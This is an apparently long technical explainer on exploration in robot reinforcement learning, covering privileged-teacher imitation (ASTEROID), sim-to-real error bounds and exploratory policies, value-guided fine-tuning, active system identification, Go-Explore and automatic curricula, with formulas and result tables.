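Rapid motor adaptation can rely on a privileged teacher because ordinary walking reveals the friction. In the three-door example, the student has to try a door to learn anything, but the teacher always walks straight to the right one. At the start, the student's observations are the same in every task, while the teacher chooses each door a third of the time. A student that copies the teacher therefore picks a door at random, and keeps doing so in later episodes because the teacher's examples never include a failure.

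DAgger, a common remedy for the failures of imitation, lets the student act and records what the teacher would do at each step. It can do worse than plain imitation, as it did in the experiments by Poddar and colleagues. Suppose the doors are ten steps away. At the same point in the same failed walk, the teacher would go left in some tasks and right in others. A student that learns this mixture chooses a new direction at every step and wanders about. A student trained by plain imitation at least commits to one door, because each of the teacher's walks leads to a single door.

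### Three doors in three rounds

Poddar and colleagues' method, ASTEROID, teaches a student to search by having it imitate a teacher that never searches. In each round, the student tries the task first, and then the teacher performs it from the beginning with the door in the same place. The student learns to predict the teacher's actions from the record of its own earlier attempts.

**Round 0.** The student has no earlier attempts to learn from. It imitates the teacher and picks a door at random in every episode.

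In round 1, the student tries one door, say A, and the teacher then shows the right one. If A worked, the teacher also goes to A. If A failed, the teacher goes to B in half of the tasks and to C in the other half. The student learns to return to a door that worked and to try another after a failure.

In round 2, the student makes two attempts before the teacher acts. If A and B both fail, the teacher always goes to C, so the student learns to do the same.

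The next table gives the resulting chance of success in each episode, assuming that the student from round 1 remembers only its latest attempt.

| Student | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After round 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After round 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The student from round 1 falls short in the third episode because it may go back to A after failing at B. Gradually lengthening the history avoids training on many such mistakes.

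The result resembles *posterior sampling*, the general form of Thompson sampling. An agent that uses posterior sampling picks one possibility in proportion to its probability given the evidence, acts as if it were true, and updates the probabilities afterwards. In symbols, the student learns

π(a | o, h) = Σ_z p(z | h) π*(a | o, z)

where o is the current observation, h is the history, z is the hidden fact, such as the right door, and π* is the teacher. After a failure at A, p(z | h) is 0 for A and 1/2 for each of the others. The student never calculates these probabilities. They come from how often the teacher chooses each door after a given history.

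The histories have to come from the student itself. An earlier method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, used histories of random behaviour. Random behaviour rarely reaches any of the doors if they are far away, so most of those histories rule out none of them. Poddar and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the extra loss from small imitation errors over K episodes grows in proportion to K with the student's own histories, but can grow with K² with a fixed set of histories.

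In many robot tasks, the robot searches within a single episode. For these tasks, the student acts until a randomly chosen moment, and then the teacher takes over. If the student has just closed its gripper on empty space, for example, it learns from the teacher moving to the cube.

### Picking up a cube without a camera

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID against ten other methods in 11 environments. The environments included grids with hidden keys and doors, mazes where the agent saw only the nearest squares, a search for household objects, and robot arms with limited sensing. The baselines included plain imitation, DAgger, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, RL², rapid motor adaptation, and combinations of imitation with reinforcement learning. With the same amount of exploration at test time, ASTEROID earned about twice the return of the baselines.

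ASTEROID also needed up to about 100 times fewer training interactions than methods based on reinforcement learning. That figure appears to exclude the teacher's own training, but the teacher trained fairly quickly. For inserting a peg, a teacher given the exact positions of the peg and hole passed 90% success in about eight hours, while reinforcement learning from a wrist camera took more than four days to reach about 10%. On a five-by-five grid, reinforcement learning learned competitive search strategies, so ASTEROID's advantage seems to be on longer and more complicated tasks.

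In the real-robot test, an arm had to pick up a cube without camera input or touch sensors. It received only the positions of its joints and gripper, so the only sign that it had missed the cube was the gripper closing completely. The researchers trained the teacher in simulation with domain randomisation and transferred the student zero-shot. After a failed grasp, the student tried other places, while a student trained by plain imitation drifted into unfamiliar positions. ASTEROID's success rate was 40% higher, but with only ten trials at random cube positions, that is at most four more successes.

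A further comparison tested Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, on finding a peg on a table and inserting it with only a wrist camera. The model first built its own control software using the simulator and three demonstrations from the teacher, then wrote short programs to control the robot during the task. It succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with about 78% for ASTEROID.

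Poddar and colleagues conclude that such models still cannot explore in this way, but much of the model's shortfall may come from handling the peg rather than searching for it. When nothing was hidden, the model succeeded about 65% of the time and the teacher about 90%, a gap of 25 points. When the positions were hidden, the gap between the model and the trained policy was only slightly larger, at 28 points.

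### What a privileged teacher cannot demonstrate

ASTEROID needs a strong teacher, although small errors in the teacher's actions didn't harm it in one test. The student also can only learn searches made up of things the teacher does. It learns to try doors because the teacher opens doors. But a teacher that is given every bus route never looks at a map, so a student that imitates it would have no example of this to copy. The sign behind the barrier poses the same problem.

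Posterior sampling has this weakness in general. Liu and colleagues calculated how well a perfect version of posterior sampling would do on the bus grid. It samples a possible set of bus destinations, rides the bus that should lead to the goal, and updates on the result. It never reads the map, because reading the map isn't the best action under any set of destinations it could sample. DREAM can learn to read the map because it directly rewards gathering information.

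The student may also search unsafely, since it copies actions that were safe for a teacher that knew where everything was. For example, a robot that knows a box contains only a cube can reasonably reach into it with confidence. Poddar and colleagues suggest explicit safety limits on the student's actions.

### New goals after deployment

Most of these policies learn to search for the kinds of goal used in training, but a household robot may get a goal that nobody anticipated. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines meta-reinforcement learning with a *behaviour foundation model*, which is trained to pursue many possible goals without task rewards.

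Such a model describes each state by a list of features, φ(s), and learns to maximise rewards of the form φ(s)·z for many different lists of weights, z. In a new task, the agent collects some rewards and finds the weights that fit them best:

z* = the z that minimises Σ_i (r_i − φ(s_i)·z)²

It then behaves as it learned to behave for those weights. This requires the robot to measure its reward after deployment, as RL² does.

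Their method, MetaBFM, trains one policy with two adjustable settings, α and β.

| α | β | What the policy pursues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The reward it has inferred for the new task |
| 1 | 0 | Novelty within the current task |
| 1 | 1 | Task reward, as in ordinary meta-reinforcement learning |

The method in the middle row can preserve the effect of an exploration bonus after training. Novelty resets in each task, so the policy learns a general habit of seeking out places it hasn't yet visited in the current task. A user can turn on this behaviour for the first few episodes and then switch to pursuing reward.

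The researchers trained the policy on 10,000 differently built simulated two-legged walkers, with a reward only for walking forwards. With α and β both set to 1, the policy walked about as well as one trained with ordinary meta-reinforcement learning. With both set to 0, it could also learn to walk backwards or crouch from the rewards it received in the new task, and it kept improving beyond the two episodes it had practised in training. Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning failed at these new goals.

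Results were weaker on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table. MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training tasks, and with the novelty setting its gripper kept reaching new parts of the table. But MetaBFM failed to generalise to the five held-out tasks, both when it followed the task reward directly and when it inferred the weights z. The arm learned to reach hidden target positions that it had visited during exploration. Inferring a new reward can only select among behaviours the policy has already learned, and the held-out tasks may have required movements it had never practised.

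## What if the real world differs from every simulated version?

A policy can learn to search for a cube or a key because the simulator contains them, but it can't learn to handle the office drawer's soft-close damper if no simulator setting includes one. The guarantees for domain randomisation don't cover that case. Even so, the simulator may be accurate enough to teach a robot how to collect useful real data.

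### How small errors add up

*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* starts from the *simulation lemma*, a result from around 1999 that limits how much return a policy can lose because its simulator was slightly wrong. The simulator and the real environment must have the same states, actions, rewards and starting state. Their transition probabilities may differ by at most ε, for every state s and action a:

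½ Σ_{s′} | P_real(s′ | s, a) − P_sim(s′ | s, a) | ≤ ε

If the reward at each of the H steps is between 0 and 1, the simulator's best policy then satisfies

sim-to-real gap ≤ 2H²ε

H appears squared because errors accumulate. At each step, the real robot ends up in a different state from the simulated one with probability at most ε, so the chance that this has happened by step h is at most hε. From then on, the robot could lose up to 1 in reward at every step. Summing hε over all H steps gives a loss of about H²ε/2. The proof uses this argument twice, once for the real environment's best policy and once for the simulator's, and the lemma's constant is somewhat larger than the argument requires.

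Suppose an episode has 100 steps, which take two seconds at fifty actions a second, and ε is 0.01. The lemma bounds the loss at 2 × 100² × 0.01 = 200, but the largest possible return is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, ε would have to be 0.0005 or less.

This definition of error is also harsh for robotics, because it depends on whether two predictions coincide, not how close they are. If a simulator predicts with certainty that a puck will stop after 50 centimetres and the real puck always stops after 50.1, ε is 1, the largest possible value.

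Transfer can succeed even when the bound is useless, and many walking robots transfer well. But a single simulator error in the wrong place can be enough to make it fail. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a five-state example in which the simulator's shortest route to the goal passes through a state the real agent can't recover from.

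Shorter simulated runs give errors less time to accumulate. With ε at 0.01, the chance of leaving the simulated course can reach 63% after 100 steps but stays below 10% after ten. In *State Revisit and Re-explore*, Chen, Xie and colleagues therefore restart an imperfect simulator from promising states in recorded real data. This requires a lot of data. They used a million steps from a wheel-legged robot learning to stand still.

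### A simulator that is wrong only at the end

The following variant of the combination lock, simplified from *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, shows how an almost perfect simulator can still produce a policy that further practice can't fix.

An agent enters a corridor, and at each of 19 steps it can continue or leave. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.5, and leaving later gives slightly less. If the agent continues all 19 times, it reaches a door with a reward of 1 behind it. The only difference between the simulator and reality is that the door opens a quarter of the time in the simulator and three quarters of the time in reality.

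Going to the door is worth 0.25 in the simulator but 0.75 in reality. Leaving immediately is worth 0.5, so the best policy in the simulator is to leave. Fine-tuning in the real world doesn't reveal the mistake, because the agent never tries the door and gets the reward the simulator predicted in every episode. Randomising the door's chance of opening between 10% and 40% wouldn't help either, since leaving would still be the best choice in every simulated version.

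Occasional random actions are no remedy:

| How the agent acts in the real corridor | Chance of reaching the door in one episode |
|---|---|
| Leaves, but takes a random action 10% of the time | 1 in 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Acts at random throughout | 1 in 524,288 |
| Continues every time | Certain |

The simulator's policy makes exploration much harder for the agent here than having no policy, because it steers the agent away from the only place where the agent could learn something new.

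In the version used for the proofs, the last step offers two actions that are equally good in the simulator. In reality, one is better by a small amount related to ε, but the agent doesn't know which. An agent that starts from scratch, usually taking the action that looks best and sometimes a random one, needs at least on the order of 2^(H/2) real episodes to find out. An agent that runs the simulator's task policy with some random actions needs at least on the order of 2^H. With H = 100 steps, these lower bounds are about 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ episodes.

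### Transferring policies that explore

In the simulator, a policy that always continues earns half as much as leaving. But it would collect the data the agent needs. In 20 real episodes, the door would open about 15 times instead of the expected five.

*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* proposes training such policies deliberately:

1. For each step h, train a set of policies in the simulator that together cover the situations an agent can be in at that step.
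2. In the real environment, run one of these policies up to step h and then take random actions until the episode ends. Repeat this with different policies and different values of h.
3. Use the real data to estimate the value of each action, which gives a new policy.
4. Test the new policy and the simulator's task policy in the real environment, and keep the better one.

If the simulator's error is small enough, the number of real episodes this takes grows only polynomially with H. The exploratory policies only have to get the agent to places where it can learn something, which usually requires less precision than solving the task.

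Step 2 includes random actions because a policy that covers everything in the simulator may not cover everything in reality. Suppose an agent has four actions. In the simulator, A leaves it where it is, while B, C and D each lead to a reward half of the time. Since B, C and D are interchangeable there, a policy that tries only A and D covers all the simulator's behaviour. In reality, either B or C leads to the reward slightly more often than the others. An agent that acts at random tries both B and C, but the exploratory policy tries neither, so we couldn't tell which is better however much data it collected.

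Random actions fail on long tasks, but here they only have to cover a short distance. The exploratory policies provably bring the agent close to every real state that matters, and the number of steps left grows only logarithmically. If five steps remain and each offers two actions, random actions reach the state once in 32 attempts on average.

### How much the guarantee requires

The theorem applies to *low-rank* environments. In these, d numbers summarise each combination of state and action, and the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of those numbers. With A possible actions, the simulator's error must satisfy

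ε ≤ λ / (64 d H A³)

where λ measures how well the simulated agent can cover the feature that is hardest to reach. To come within Δ of the best possible return, the agent then needs a number of real episodes proportional to

d² H¹⁶ / Δ⁸

multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

For the lock in the proofs, the condition becomes ε ≤ 1/(8192H). With H = 20 steps, the simulator may be wrong by at most about six parts in a million. At that error, the simulation lemma already guarantees that the simulator's task policy loses no more than 0.005 out of a best return of about 0.5. Exploratory policies can remove only this small loss.

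The polynomial is also very large. With 20 steps, H¹⁶ is about 7 × 10²⁰, while 2²⁰ is about a million. Even with every other factor set to 1, H¹⁶ is smaller than 2^H only for locks longer than about 108 steps. The theorem is therefore best understood as a result about how difficulty grows, not a prediction of how long a robot would take.

In practice, the method seems to work well beyond these limits. In one test, the last transition of a lock succeeded a quarter of the time in the simulator and three quarters of the time in the target, an error of 0.5. The method quickly found the best policy, while the alternatives failed throughout. The paper leaves open whether the theorem needs such a strict condition.

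Another of the algorithm's assumptions matters more for hard exploration: that it can find the best policy in the simulator for any reward it chooses. This presumes that exploration in simulation is already solved, and exploration bonuses may be needed there. The researchers suggest random network distillation as one way to produce the exploratory policies.

### A hanging ball, a nail and a puck

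For their robot experiments, the researchers used a different way to get varied behaviour. They trained several policies at once, together with a classifier that guesses from a state which policy produced it. Policy i earns the task reward plus a multiple of

log q(i | s)

where q(i | s) is the probability that the classifier assigns to policy i in state s. With 15 policies, this term is about −2.7 when the classifier can only guess, and close to zero when it is sure of the right answer. The policies therefore learn to attempt the task in recognisably different ways. In the target environment they stay fixed and collect data, and a separate policy learns from it.

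| Task | Target environment | Data from exploratory policies | Data from the task policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a hanging ball with a chopstick | Altered simulator | Learned the task | Never found a reward |
| Hammer a nail into a board | Altered simulator | Learned faster, to a much higher success rate | Learned slowly |
| Push a puck to the edge of a table | Real Franka arm | Succeeded in 6 of 6 runs | Succeeded in 0 of 6 runs |

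The ball task is the closest to hard exploration, because the robot earned a reward in the target environment only if it touched the ball. That environment doubled the rate at which the robot acted and changed the limits on its movements. The researchers saved exploratory policies throughout training and picked several that sometimes touched the ball after the change, which gave the learning algorithm its first rewards. Policies trained only to differ from one another, without any task reward, did much worse, so it helped to explore near a reasonable solution.

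In the hammering task, both methods used domain randomisation, which varied the nail's position, stiffness, radius, mass and damping, and the size of the board. The nail in the target environment had a position and stiffness well outside those ranges, but the exploratory policies still produced much more useful data than the task policy.

The puck task involved a real robot and a 7.5-centimetre puck. Training the 15 exploratory policies took 20 million simulated steps, or about three hours, and the real fine-tuning took about 90 minutes. Both methods used this reward:

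r = −‖hand − puck‖² − ‖puck − goal‖² + 1 (if the puck is at the goal) − 1 (if it falls off the table)

The first two terms reward the robot for getting closer to the puck and for moving the puck closer to the goal, so it gets guidance before it succeeds. The exploratory policies pushed the puck more often than the task policy did, which produced more data about how the puck moved.

Each method had only six runs, but if the two methods were equally good, all six successes would go to the exploratory policies by chance only once in 924 times. The more serious limitation is that all the runs involve one task on one robot. The experiments also don't include a real-world task with a sparse reward, since the ball task was only simulated.

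### The simulator's value function as a guide

*Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2025) transfers the simulator's estimate of which states are promising, rather than the policy. The reasoning is that a simulation may give the wrong force for swinging a hammer but still correctly show that the hammer should move towards the nail.

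Let V_sim(s) be the return that the simulator-trained policy would still earn from state s in the simulator. During real training, the robot's reward for moving from s to s′ is

r̄ = r(s) + γ V_sim(s′) − V_sim(s)

where γ is a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose a push moves a puck to a position where V_sim is higher by 1. Ignoring the discount, the robot earns an extra 1 immediately. If the real puck hardly moves because the table is rougher than expected, the robot earns almost nothing extra and can learn to push harder. It doesn't have to wait until the end of the task to find out.

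Adding a reward of this form normally leaves the best policy unchanged, because the changes in V_sim cancel out over a long episode. Yin and colleagues also shorten the period over which the robot maximises reward to one or four steps, depending on the learning algorithm. The robot therefore needs real data only to learn the immediate effects of its actions, while V_sim accounts for the later effects.

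For this to work, V_sim must be *improvable* in the real world. In every state, some real action a must satisfy

r(s) + γ E_real[ V_sim(s′) | s, a ] ≥ V_sim(s)

In other words, the robot can always make the kind of progress the simulator predicted, though perhaps with a different action. Yin and colleagues give the example of a pendulum with friction that the simulator lacks. If the motor can supply extra torque to cancel the friction, every simulated movement is still possible.

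The office drawer shows where this may fail. A soft-close damper only makes the drawer harder to pull, so a strong enough robot can still follow V_sim. But if the robot has to press a catch before pulling, V_sim gives it no reason to press it, because pressing achieves nothing in the simulator. The corridor with the misjudged door causes a similar problem, because V_sim favours leaving immediately and would guide the robot away from the door.

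When V_sim is improvable, the guarantee becomes much stronger. Let ε_V be the largest difference, over all states, between V_sim and the best possible real return. With a four-step horizon and an exact model of the real physics, an earlier result limits the loss to about 24ε_V, leaving out constants, and the new one limits it to about 0.96ε_V.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with a real Franka arm. It reached 100% success within an hour at hammering a nail and at pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball, although the simulator modelled the towel and the ball as rigid pucks. It reached 70% within two hours at inserting a table leg into a hole. Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse. The extra reward without the short horizon also did worse, so both parts seem to matter.

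Zero-shot policies performed poorly on all five tasks, including those trained with domain randomisation (with and without memory) and with DORAEMON's automatic ranges. Yin and colleagues conclude that the simulator was wrong in ways that no parameter setting could fix. That is plausible for the towel task, but the evidence is weaker for the puck task, because the ranges they list for it cover only the puck's starting position, not its friction or mass.

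The method requires the objects' positions, and Yin and colleagues found that tuning it on the real robot was time-consuming. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping group, removes the need for object positions. It trains a model in simulation to predict, from the robot's raw observations, what will happen, what reward will follow and how promising the result is. The simulated data deliberately include mistakes and recoveries, because a robot that plans with the model will consider many bad actions and must be able to recognise them.

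On the real robot, the method retrains only the part that predicts what happens next. The parts that estimate reward and value stay fixed, so new data can't overwrite what the robot has learned about the task. Those estimates don't have to be exact, as long as they rank better states above worse ones. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the method improved performance on two insertion tasks for an arm and two walking tasks for a four-legged robot, including one on a slippery slope. The other fine-tuning methods made little progress or got worse.

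### Choosing a movement that reveals the physics

If the simulator has the right mechanisms and only its parameter values are wrong, a robot can try to measure those values. *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy in simulation purely to make movements that reveal unknown parameters. In the paper's example, a robot must know a ball's mass to hit it to a particular place, but almost any hit will provide information about the mass.

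A robot can learn more from some movements than from others. Suppose it pushes a puck across a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.2. A puck released at 0.7 metres per second slides 12.5 centimetres, and one released at 1.4 metres per second slides 50. If the camera can measure the distance to within a centimetre, the slow push determines the friction coefficient to within about 0.016, and the fast one to within about 0.004. Without a push, the puck stays still whatever the friction, so the robot learns nothing about it.

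ASID measures this sensitivity with the *Fisher information*. Let f_θ(s, a) be the next state that the simulator predicts with parameters θ, and let σ be the size of the random noise in the real movement. The information that policy π collects is

I(θ, π) = (1/σ²) E[ Σ_h g_h g_hᵀ ], where g_h = ∂f_θ(s_h, a_h)/∂θ

The matrix is a sum over the steps of an episode, and it is large when small changes in the parameters would have led to very different movements. Its inverse limits how accurately any unbiased method can estimate the parameters, so the policy is trained to minimise the trace of the inverse, the sum of its diagonal entries.

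This sum depends on θ, which the robot doesn't yet know, so Memmel and colleagues average it over many simulators. Domain randomisation thus trains the policy that takes the measurements. The full method works as follows:

1. Train the exploration policy across randomised simulators.
2. Run it on the real robot, typically for a single episode.
3. Find the parameters with which the simulator best reproduces the recorded movement when it repeats the same actions.
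4. Train the task policy with those parameters and run it zero-shot.

They compared it with domain randomisation on two real tasks. In one, the robot had to balance a rod with an unknown weight distribution on a narrow support. In the other, it had to slide a puck into a target zone on a waxed board, where each shot moved the wax and changed the friction.

| Task | ASID | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
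| Balance a rod | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Slide a puck into the near zone | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Slide a puck into the far zone | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The rod result is fairly convincing despite the small sample. The puck result is less so, because a difference of 7 to 3 in ten trials each could easily be chance. Both tasks are unusually difficult for domain randomisation because the robot makes a single decision, where to grip the rod or how hard to hit the puck. Unlike a walking robot, it cannot infer the physics along the way. In simulation, the randomised policy always picked up the rod at the same point.

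The method failed most often when the rod's centre of mass was near its middle, where different parameter values could explain the same movement. Telling a heavy load from a weak motor is a similar problem. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) plans movements that let the robot tell the parameters apart. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) applies active exploration to legged robots, and *Poke and Strike* (2025) trains exploration policies that take the later task into account.

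All this helps only if some setting of the simulator matches reality. ASID assumes that one does, and it was among the methods that did poorly on Yin and colleagues' five tasks. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, point out that parameters identified for one simulator may not suit another, because simulators calculate physics differently. A fitted friction value may therefore partly compensate for the simulator's other errors and differ from the floor's true friction.

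They also argue that making a simulator more realistic can make training harder, because realistic limits on the robot restrict what the policy can explore. They propose training the policy first in a simulator that constrains only the geometry of the robot's movements, then transferring it to a realistic simulator before the real robot. This is a proposal in a position paper, but it identifies a conflict in simulated training, because the accuracy that makes transfer easier may also make the reward harder to find.

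### When is it worth trying something else?

Exploring in the real world has drawbacks, and a robot that already works may gain little from it. In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study whether to explore when a simulator was once accurate but may be out of date. In their main example, a retailer that orders its usual amount and sells out can't tell from its records whether a larger order would have sold too. Updating the simulator with these records can leave its mistake uncorrected indefinitely, just as fine-tuning does in the corridor.

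They prove that if nothing has changed, more data can't improve the existing policy, and trying worse actions only loses money. But if conditions keep drifting and the change affects only actions the policy never takes, the loss from ignoring those actions can grow with the square of the time the system runs. The operator can't tell these cases apart without trying an action the policy doesn't recommend.

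Parikh and colleagues recommend a limited experiment rather than exploration everywhere when mistakes are expensive and conditions may not have changed. In their simulations of a fleet of vending machines, the choice of strategy hardly mattered when mistakes were cheap, since no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive, updating from ordinary sales worked best if demand had shifted at only a few machines, while limited experiments did best in most scenarios if it had shifted at many. A fleet of robots could do the same by having a few robots try other actions for a fixed period while the rest keep the current policy.

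## Can chosen starting states and curricula replace exploration bonuses?

A real robot has to start each attempt from wherever it is, but a simulator can start an episode from any state, including one where the robot has almost finished the task. Engineers can use this to make a rare reward common without an exploration bonus.

### Starting near the end of the lock

On the 20-step lock, random play from the beginning succeeds about once in a million episodes. If each episode starts five steps from the end, random play needs only five correct choices and succeeds on average once in 2⁵ = 32 episodes.

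Once the agent has learned those five choices, the engineer can move the start back to ten steps from the end, so the agent has to guess only the five new choices. Four such stages cover the whole lock in about 128 episodes on average, provided the agent remembers each correct sequence after one success.

The *reset distribution* is the set of states from which episodes start, with the frequency of each. It doesn't have to change during training. Suppose every episode starts at one of the lock's 20 positions, chosen at random. Random play then succeeds with probability

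(1/20) × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2²⁰) ≈ 1/20

Most of these successes come from starting states with one or two choices left. The agent learns from them what to do in those states, which makes it more likely to succeed from one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning.

Varying the start can raise the average chance of success on this lock because some starts are easy, whereas varying the friction couldn't. The agent also learns backwards from the reward, while with an exploration bonus it explores forwards from the beginning.

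The hard part is finding states that lie on the way to the reward.

### How Go-Explore finds its own starting states

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to prevent detachment and derailment, the two ways an agent with a bonus can fail to get back to promising places. It keeps an *archive* of places it has reached. Since a game has too many states to store, the algorithm groups similar states into *cells*. In the basic Atari version, it shrinks each frame to a tiny greyscale picture, and all frames with the same tiny picture share a cell. For each cell, the archive holds a saved simulator state and the best sequence of actions found for getting there. The search repeats four steps:

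1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a probability proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C counts how often exploration has visited that cell.
2. Return to the cell by restoring its saved state.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions. Each action usually repeats the one before, so the agent keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent reached a known cell with a higher score or in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

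The weight in step 1 has almost the same form as a count-based bonus, but it determines where the next search starts, not the reward a policy receives. Returning to that starting state doesn't depend on a neural network, which could forget how to reach it.

The search produces a sequence of actions that works only if the game plays out exactly the same way each time. A second phase therefore trains a policy in a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action. Episodes start near the end of a recorded sequence, and the starting point moves back towards the beginning as the policy learns to match the recorded score.

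In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues reported these average scores for the final policies, which used no knowledge specific to each game:

| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier score | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 3,282 | 12,326 |

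When the researchers defined cells by the agent's room and position, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* also by the level and the keys it held, the average scores rose to 1,731,645 on that game and 102,571 on *Pitfall!*. The *Montezuma's Revenge* score is above the human record, which they put at 1.2 million, and the *Pitfall!* score is close to the maximum of 112,000.

Go-Explore also used far more experience than the bonus methods. For most of the games in the table, each policy learned from ten searches of two billion frames and then trained for another ten billion. The RND agent used about two billion frames in total. But more training alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because scores with bonuses mostly levelled off or fell when Taïga and colleagues trained for longer.

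### A direct comparison with a bonus

The clearest comparison is the simulated shelf task, where the arm with a count-based bonus found no reward in two billion frames. Go-Explore built its cells from the same features as the bonus and found a successful sequence for every shelf in all 200 runs, using 20 million frames per run. Training on those sequences produced a reliable policy in 198 of the 200 runs.

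This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting states, because Go-Explore also searched without training a policy and explored with long stretches of similar actions. But both methods had the same information about which features mattered, and the bonus agent had more frames than any successful Go-Explore run used across its two phases.

Another version of Go-Explore trains a policy to travel to the chosen cell instead of restoring a saved state, and then explores from there. With cells based on room and position, it averaged 97,728 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall!*. Both scores are far above any that bonuses had achieved, but well below those of the version that restored states.

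Travelling back helps the algorithm avoid routes that depend on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. If the algorithm saves the simulator state whenever a random dash gets the robot a little further across, a series of lucky moves will eventually take it straight through the traffic. The algorithm keeps this route in its archive because it is shorter than the overpass, but no policy can repeat it because the cars are in different places every time. A robot that had to start from the roadside on each attempt would rarely get across that way and would be more likely to learn to use the overpass.

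### Practising at the edge of ability

Starting from many different states can waste a lot of practice. Suppose an agent has learned the last ten steps of the lock and guesses the rest. The table compares choosing its starting position uniformly with choosing each position with probability proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current chance of success from that position.

| Steps from the end | p | p(1 − p) | Share of episodes, uniform | Share of episodes, by p(1 − p) |
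|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 11 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 5% | 38% |
| 12 | 1/4 | 0.19 | 5% | 28% |
| 13 | 1/8 | 0.11 | 5% | 16% |
| 14 to 20 | 1/16 or less | 0.06 or less | 35% | 18% |

Under uniform sampling, the agent spends half of its episodes practising what it has already mastered, and it starts about a third of them where it will almost certainly fail. Domain randomisation has the same weakness when some contexts are easy and others are still impossible. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) points out that many uniformly sampled game levels add little to what the agent learns.

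Automatic curricula are meant to avoid this waste by matching training contexts to the agent's current ability. Automatic domain randomisation does this with ranges of physical parameters, while other methods choose or build whole environments, such as mazes.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, started from two ways of generating mazes that both go wrong. Blocks placed at random rarely form walls, so the agent never learns to get around them. A program rewarded for making the agent fail simply walls off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, trains a maze builder together with two policies. The *protagonist* is the policy the engineer wants to use, and the *antagonist* attempts the same mazes. The builder earns

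regret = return of the antagonist − return of the protagonist

If success is worth 1, the builder's reward is 0 for an impossible maze, where both policies score 0, and also for a maze that both can solve. The reward is 1 when only the antagonist can solve the maze, so the builder is rewarded for making mazes that are difficult but possible. As the protagonist improves, the builder has to make harder mazes to keep getting this reward. PAIRED's protagonist did better in unfamiliar mazes than policies trained on random or worst-case mazes.

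*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED as slow to adapt because its environment builder also has to learn. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports changes that made PAIRED perform comparably to curricula that replay old environments.

Replay needs no builder. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, let the simulator generate levels at random and choose which ones the agent should play again. Each level's score is the average size of the error in the agent's predicted return during its latest attempt. The agent should predict its return well on a level it always solves or always fails, and badly on one it has only started to solve. The probability of replaying a level is

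P(level) = (1 − ρ) P_S(level) + ρ P_C(level)

P_S favours levels with high scores, and P_C favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, since their scores may be out of date. ρ controls the balance between them. The method clearly improved test results on 10 of the 16 Procgen games compared with uniform sampling.

Later versions of the method use other scores meant to estimate regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked two of these on 2,500 levels of a task in which a simulated wheeled robot navigates with a laser rangefinder. One score was unrelated to p(1 − p) and rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the robot had already mastered. The other was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked as high as useful ones. The researchers suspect that the robot, which observes only part of its surroundings, can't predict its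 return accurately enough for either score to work.

Their own method, *Sampling for Learnability*, measures p directly. It regularly runs the current policy on random levels (5,000 by default) and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). Half of the training levels come from this selection and half are random. In the formula, p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the policy can still improve.

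In all four sets of tasks, this gave better results on each method's hardest solvable levels than domain randomisation or Prioritized Level Replay. For a single navigating robot, all the methods had about the same average success, so the benefit was confined to the hard levels. With several robots at once, the older curricula didn't beat domain randomisation. All the tasks were deterministic and ended in either success or failure.

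None of these curricula would help an agent open the 20-step lock if only the friction varied. The success rate p would be close to zero in every context, and so would p(1 − p). A PAIRED antagonist that never opened the lock would produce no regret. Prioritized Level Replay would have no prediction errors to rank levels by, because the agent would correctly predict a return of zero everywhere. A curriculum that chooses among tasks needs at least some that are easy enough for the agent to solve by chance.

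### Generating starting states for a robot arm

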